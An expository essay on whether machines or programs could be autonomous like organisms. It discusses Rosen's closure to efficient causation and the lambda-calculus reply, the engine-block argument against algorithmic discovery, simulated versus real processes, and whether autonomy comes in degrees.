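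A machine that nobody could copy or restore would be a more direct reply. Suppose a rover stored everything it had learned as electric charges that leaked away unless it kept renewing them. Measuring the charges would disturb them, and tiny differences between circuits would make one rover's settings useless in another. A long power failure would destroy the rover's skills permanently, so it would have to keep acting to preserve them.

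Being irreplaceable would not be enough to give the rover a stake in anything, since nobody can restore a burnt painting and paintings have no stake in anything. The rover differs from a painting because its own activity preserves what it could lose. But its engineers would have made it vulnerable by giving up the separation between software and hardware, so what it had learned would no longer be a program in the usual sense. Its wheels and circuits would also still survive the power failure.

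### Rosen's argument against computable life

Rosen argued that organisms are closed to efficient causation, which means that they produce everything that does the making within them. He also argued that no computer could fully model such a system. *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, by Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), sets out his account of an organism in three equations:

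B = f(A)

f = Φ(B)

Φ = β(f)

Here f is metabolism, which turns materials A into products B. The function Φ, which Rosen called repair, makes f from those products, and β, which he called replication, makes Φ. Something must then make β, and so on indefinitely. Rosen stopped this regress by letting the products of metabolism do the replicating, so that β = B and the third equation becomes Φ = B(f).

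His argument that computers cannot model this loop runs roughly as follows:

1. If a computer can model a system, it can calculate each of the system's functions and halt after a finite number of steps.
2. Such a model must represent the different roles of a component as separate states.
3. In a closed loop, B is both a product and a maker. If the model separates these roles, the maker needs another maker, and the regress returns.
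4. The calculation therefore never ends, so no computer can model the system.

Mossio and colleagues reply with the lambda calculus, a mathematical language in which the same expression can be a function, its input or its output. Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives

f = [f(A)(f)](f(A)),

which contains only f and A. The task is to find an f that the right-hand side leaves unchanged. Mathematicians call this a fixed point. For example, 2 is a fixed point of "halve the number and add 1". The lambda calculus has a standard procedure for constructing fixed points, and it produces a solution here. In effect, program f writes program B, which writes program Φ, which writes f again.

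*Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) also accepts that such a solution exists. A finite program can describe the loop, even though the loop may run forever. Mossio and colleagues do not claim that their solution resembles a real metabolism. Gatherer and Galpin (2013), in *Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra*, built a version with three consecutive reactions and discussed how far it realised Rosen's system.

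Rosen's defenders have two main answers. Some argue that his definitions are impredicative, meaning that they define a thing in terms of a collection that includes it, and that computers cannot handle such definitions. Mossio and colleagues reply that Rosen's equations are merely circular, and that some impredicative systems are computable anyway. Two of the defenders, Chemero and Turvey, later gave up the claim that impredicative definitions are necessarily non-computable.

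Rubin and colleagues instead defend Rosen by insisting that a computation must halt, which would mean that the programs that keep writing one another do not count as a computation. This definition is unusual. It would also exclude the software that controls a traffic light, which computes every change of the lights but is supposed to run indefinitely. Rubin and colleagues accept that living systems would be processes that do not halt, so it is unclear why a model of a living system should have to halt.

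They also appeal to the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve: deciding for every program whether it will eventually stop. They infer that no one could guarantee closure for an arbitrary system. But particular cases can be easy even when a general method is impossible, and a simulation can run whether or not anyone can predict how it will end. They also object that the equations Mossio and colleagues use misrepresent Rosen's scheme. But Mossio and colleagues also solved the variant that Rosen used in his own proof.

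| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| Organisms are the material systems closed to efficient causation | Rosen's definition |
| The products of metabolism also carry out replication | An assumption about organisms |
| Systems closed to efficient causation have no computable model | Rosen's theorem, whose proof is disputed |
| A computation has to halt | A definition that differs from standard usage |
| The three equations have a computable solution | Proved in the lambda calculus |

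*An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) explains that replication should be treated as a postulate about living things because it doesn't follow from the structure of Rosen's model, although Rosen thought it did.

Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, finds that Rosen also assumes one can model living systems without regard to time and without regard to their materials. Enactivists reject both assumptions. The second also makes it awkward to cite Rosen in support of Soto and Sonnenschein, who think that an organism's materials are essential to what it does.

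Mossio and colleagues allow that a full model of life might be impossible to compute for other reasons, such as chaotic changes that digital steps cannot follow accurately, but they know of no formal proof. They also agree with Rosen that a computer has only one efficient cause, the part that reads and carries out instructions, and that no computer built so far produces this part by running a program. Their solution shows that a computer can simulate closure, but not that it can have closure.

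### The engine block and the coconut

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that no algorithm could reproduce everything organisms do, because organisms can discover properties that an algorithm cannot. Their example is an engine block, which can drive a car, form the chassis of a tractor, hold down papers or crack a coconut on one of its corners. They argue that nobody can list all such uses in advance or deduce one from another. An algorithm starts with a fixed stock of objects, properties and operations. It can combine these in new ways, but it cannot find a property that was not already at least implicit in them.

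They apply this to a robot that uses an engine block as a paperweight and has the goal of opening a coconut. By moving at random, the robot might discover that the block is hard and sharp, but it would have no way to determine that this mattered more than being able to push the block to the left. If the solution took several steps, the robot could not determine whether it was making progress until it succeeded.

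Jaeger and colleagues also argue that organisms must recognise what is relevant by some process that is not an algorithm. They reason that before a system can search for a solution, it must decide which features of the world to include in the search. If it made that decision by another search, it would first have to decide what to include in that search, and so on without end.

Both papers compare this limit with Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which state that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The comparison is suggestive, but Gödel's proof concerns formal systems, and nobody has proved a corresponding theorem about organisms or physical objects.

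Algorithms may also need less specified in advance than Roli and colleagues suppose. An alphabet of 26 letters can express sentences nobody has listed, and a detailed physical simulation could show that a corner breaks a shell even if no programmer had labelled the corner as a tool. Roli and colleagues would say that the discovery was implicit in the simulation, but by that reasoning a crow's inventions might be implicit in the laws of physics. Treating the two differently requires assuming that living things do something physical that no algorithm could reproduce, which is what the argument was meant to show.

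The regress about relevance must stop somewhere for organisms too. Jaeger and colleagues explain that a bacterium distinguishes food from poison using habits that evolved through trial and error in countless ancestors. A program could also begin with preferences it had not chosen, and revise them. Its preferences would have come from a designer, but that is a difference in their origin, not in whether the process is an algorithm.

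Roli and colleagues have some evidence from artificial life. In Avida, a program that simulates evolution, digital organisms evolve to use new sources of food, but only because programmers defined those sources as food. Such simulations also tend to stop becoming more complex. This plateau fits the argument, although limited computing power or overly simple surroundings could also cause it. Another of their examples, mathematical discovery, is less convincing now that AI systems have proved long-standing conjectures.

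New achievements might not settle the matter, because a critic can say afterwards that almost any discovery was already implicit. Roli and colleagues consider the objection that observers might be unable to tell true agency from a good imitation. More fundamentally, they claim that an algorithm cannot discover what is useful because it wants nothing, and that it wants nothing because it does not produce and maintain itself. The engine block example therefore cannot show that programs lack constitutive autonomy, because it already assumes that they lack it.

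### Simulated digestion and simulated calculation

A simulated pocket calculator really does add 7 and 5, because calculation only has to produce the right relations between symbols, which a simulation can preserve. But digestion must change the chemistry of food, so a simulated stomach doesn't digest any bread.

Critics think life is like digestion, in that simulating it on a computer does not produce the real thing. Jaeger and colleagues accept that computers can approximate many living processes, but think it is a mistake to infer that the processes are themselves computations. They point out that "computation" originally meant a routine a person carried out with symbols, not a theory of the physical world.

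Rosen's analysis of causes makes the objection more precise. An enzyme drives a reaction in a cell, but in a simulation of the cell it is data that the processor changes, along with the simulated molecules around it. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* explains that Rosen classed running software as a machine because the efficient causes of its components lie outside it.

In 1974, Varela, Maturana and Uribe published a simulation in which a catalyst produces pieces of membrane. The simulation shows how a self-producing system might work, but it does not make the chemicals it depicts. Rubin and colleagues add that even within the model, the essential catalysts came from outside the system.

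The changes in the computer's memory are real, though. Simulating the production of molecules makes no molecules, just as simulated digestion digests no food. But if a system's components are programs, as Nivel and Thórisson proposed, producing them is more like calculation, because a program that writes another program has really written it. Likewise, the two programs that restart each other are really running, and they produce software rather than simulate the production of something else.

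A critic could still object that the processor, not the program, carries out all the operations that maintain the program. One possible reply is to use Schwitzgebel's idea of treating the hardware as the environment, so that the processor is to programs what the laws of physics are to a cell. But unlike the laws of physics, a processor has to be manufactured, needs power and wears out. A program that depends on a processor is more like a virus that depends on a host. Soto and Sonnenschein deny that viruses are agents, because viruses rely on the cells they infect to copy them.

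A self-writing system can produce and maintain an organisation of programs, but not the physical system that runs them. It is constitutively autonomous only if the definition counts programs as components.

### Kinds and degrees of autonomy

The robot in its plastic shell does more to maintain itself than an ordinary rover and much less than a bacterium. If autonomy comes in degrees, this comparison is more informative than deciding whether the robot is autonomous. One could compare systems by how many of their own parts they make, how much damage they can repair and how far their existence depends on their activity. Jaeger attributes "a certain degree of autonomy" to machines because they can select from a range of tasks without direct human intervention, but he thinks their goals are always imposed from outside.

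Veloz (2025), in *Toward aitiopoietic cognition*, suggests that machines might come closer to organisms through artificial evolution, materials that process information, regulation of their internal conditions and coordination between several levels of organisation. One of his examples is the xenobot, a cluster of frog skin and heart cells that moves around and pushes objects. He thinks future systems will need physical materials in which information processing and self-repair are the same activity. His approach might produce autonomous artefacts, but they would have little in common with a program that can move from one computer to another.

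Opponents of the graded view argue that nothing lies between a machine and an organism. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) treats closure to efficient causation as all-or-nothing. The paper compares a machine to a curve drawn with short straight lines. Shortening the lines improves the approximation but never produces a true curve, and adding components to a machine likewise never produces closure.

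Closure may well be all-or-nothing once one has decided what a system may take from outside, but gradual additions might still produce it. If a group of robots made everything it needed except processors, adding a processor factory that the group could build and repair might close the system. The first living things presumably arose from parts that did not yet form a closed system.

The limit on what a system may take from outside can also be a matter of degree, since organisms differ in how much they import ready-made. Even Rubin and colleagues, who deny that language models have constitutive autonomy, describe the models' memory and feedback loops as "engineered approximations of closure". If some systems approximate closure better than others, we can compare them without claiming that any has reached it.

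Jaeger and colleagues, however, think a graded scale would hide the most important difference between organisms and machines. Organisms have purposes of their own, while machines have only the purposes people give them. On a scale where a thermostat is slightly autonomous, a better thermostat would be more autonomous, even though neither has anything at stake. For this reason, Jaeger would avoid the term "AI agent" altogether.

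Soto and Sonnenschein also see a practical danger. They hold people entirely responsible for any harm AI systems cause, and talk of a machine's own agency could obscure that responsibility. A single scale of autonomy would make the problem worse, because a rover could score highly just by steering well. Separate scales for behaviour and self-production, like the two axes that Vernon and colleagues use, would avoid this confusion.
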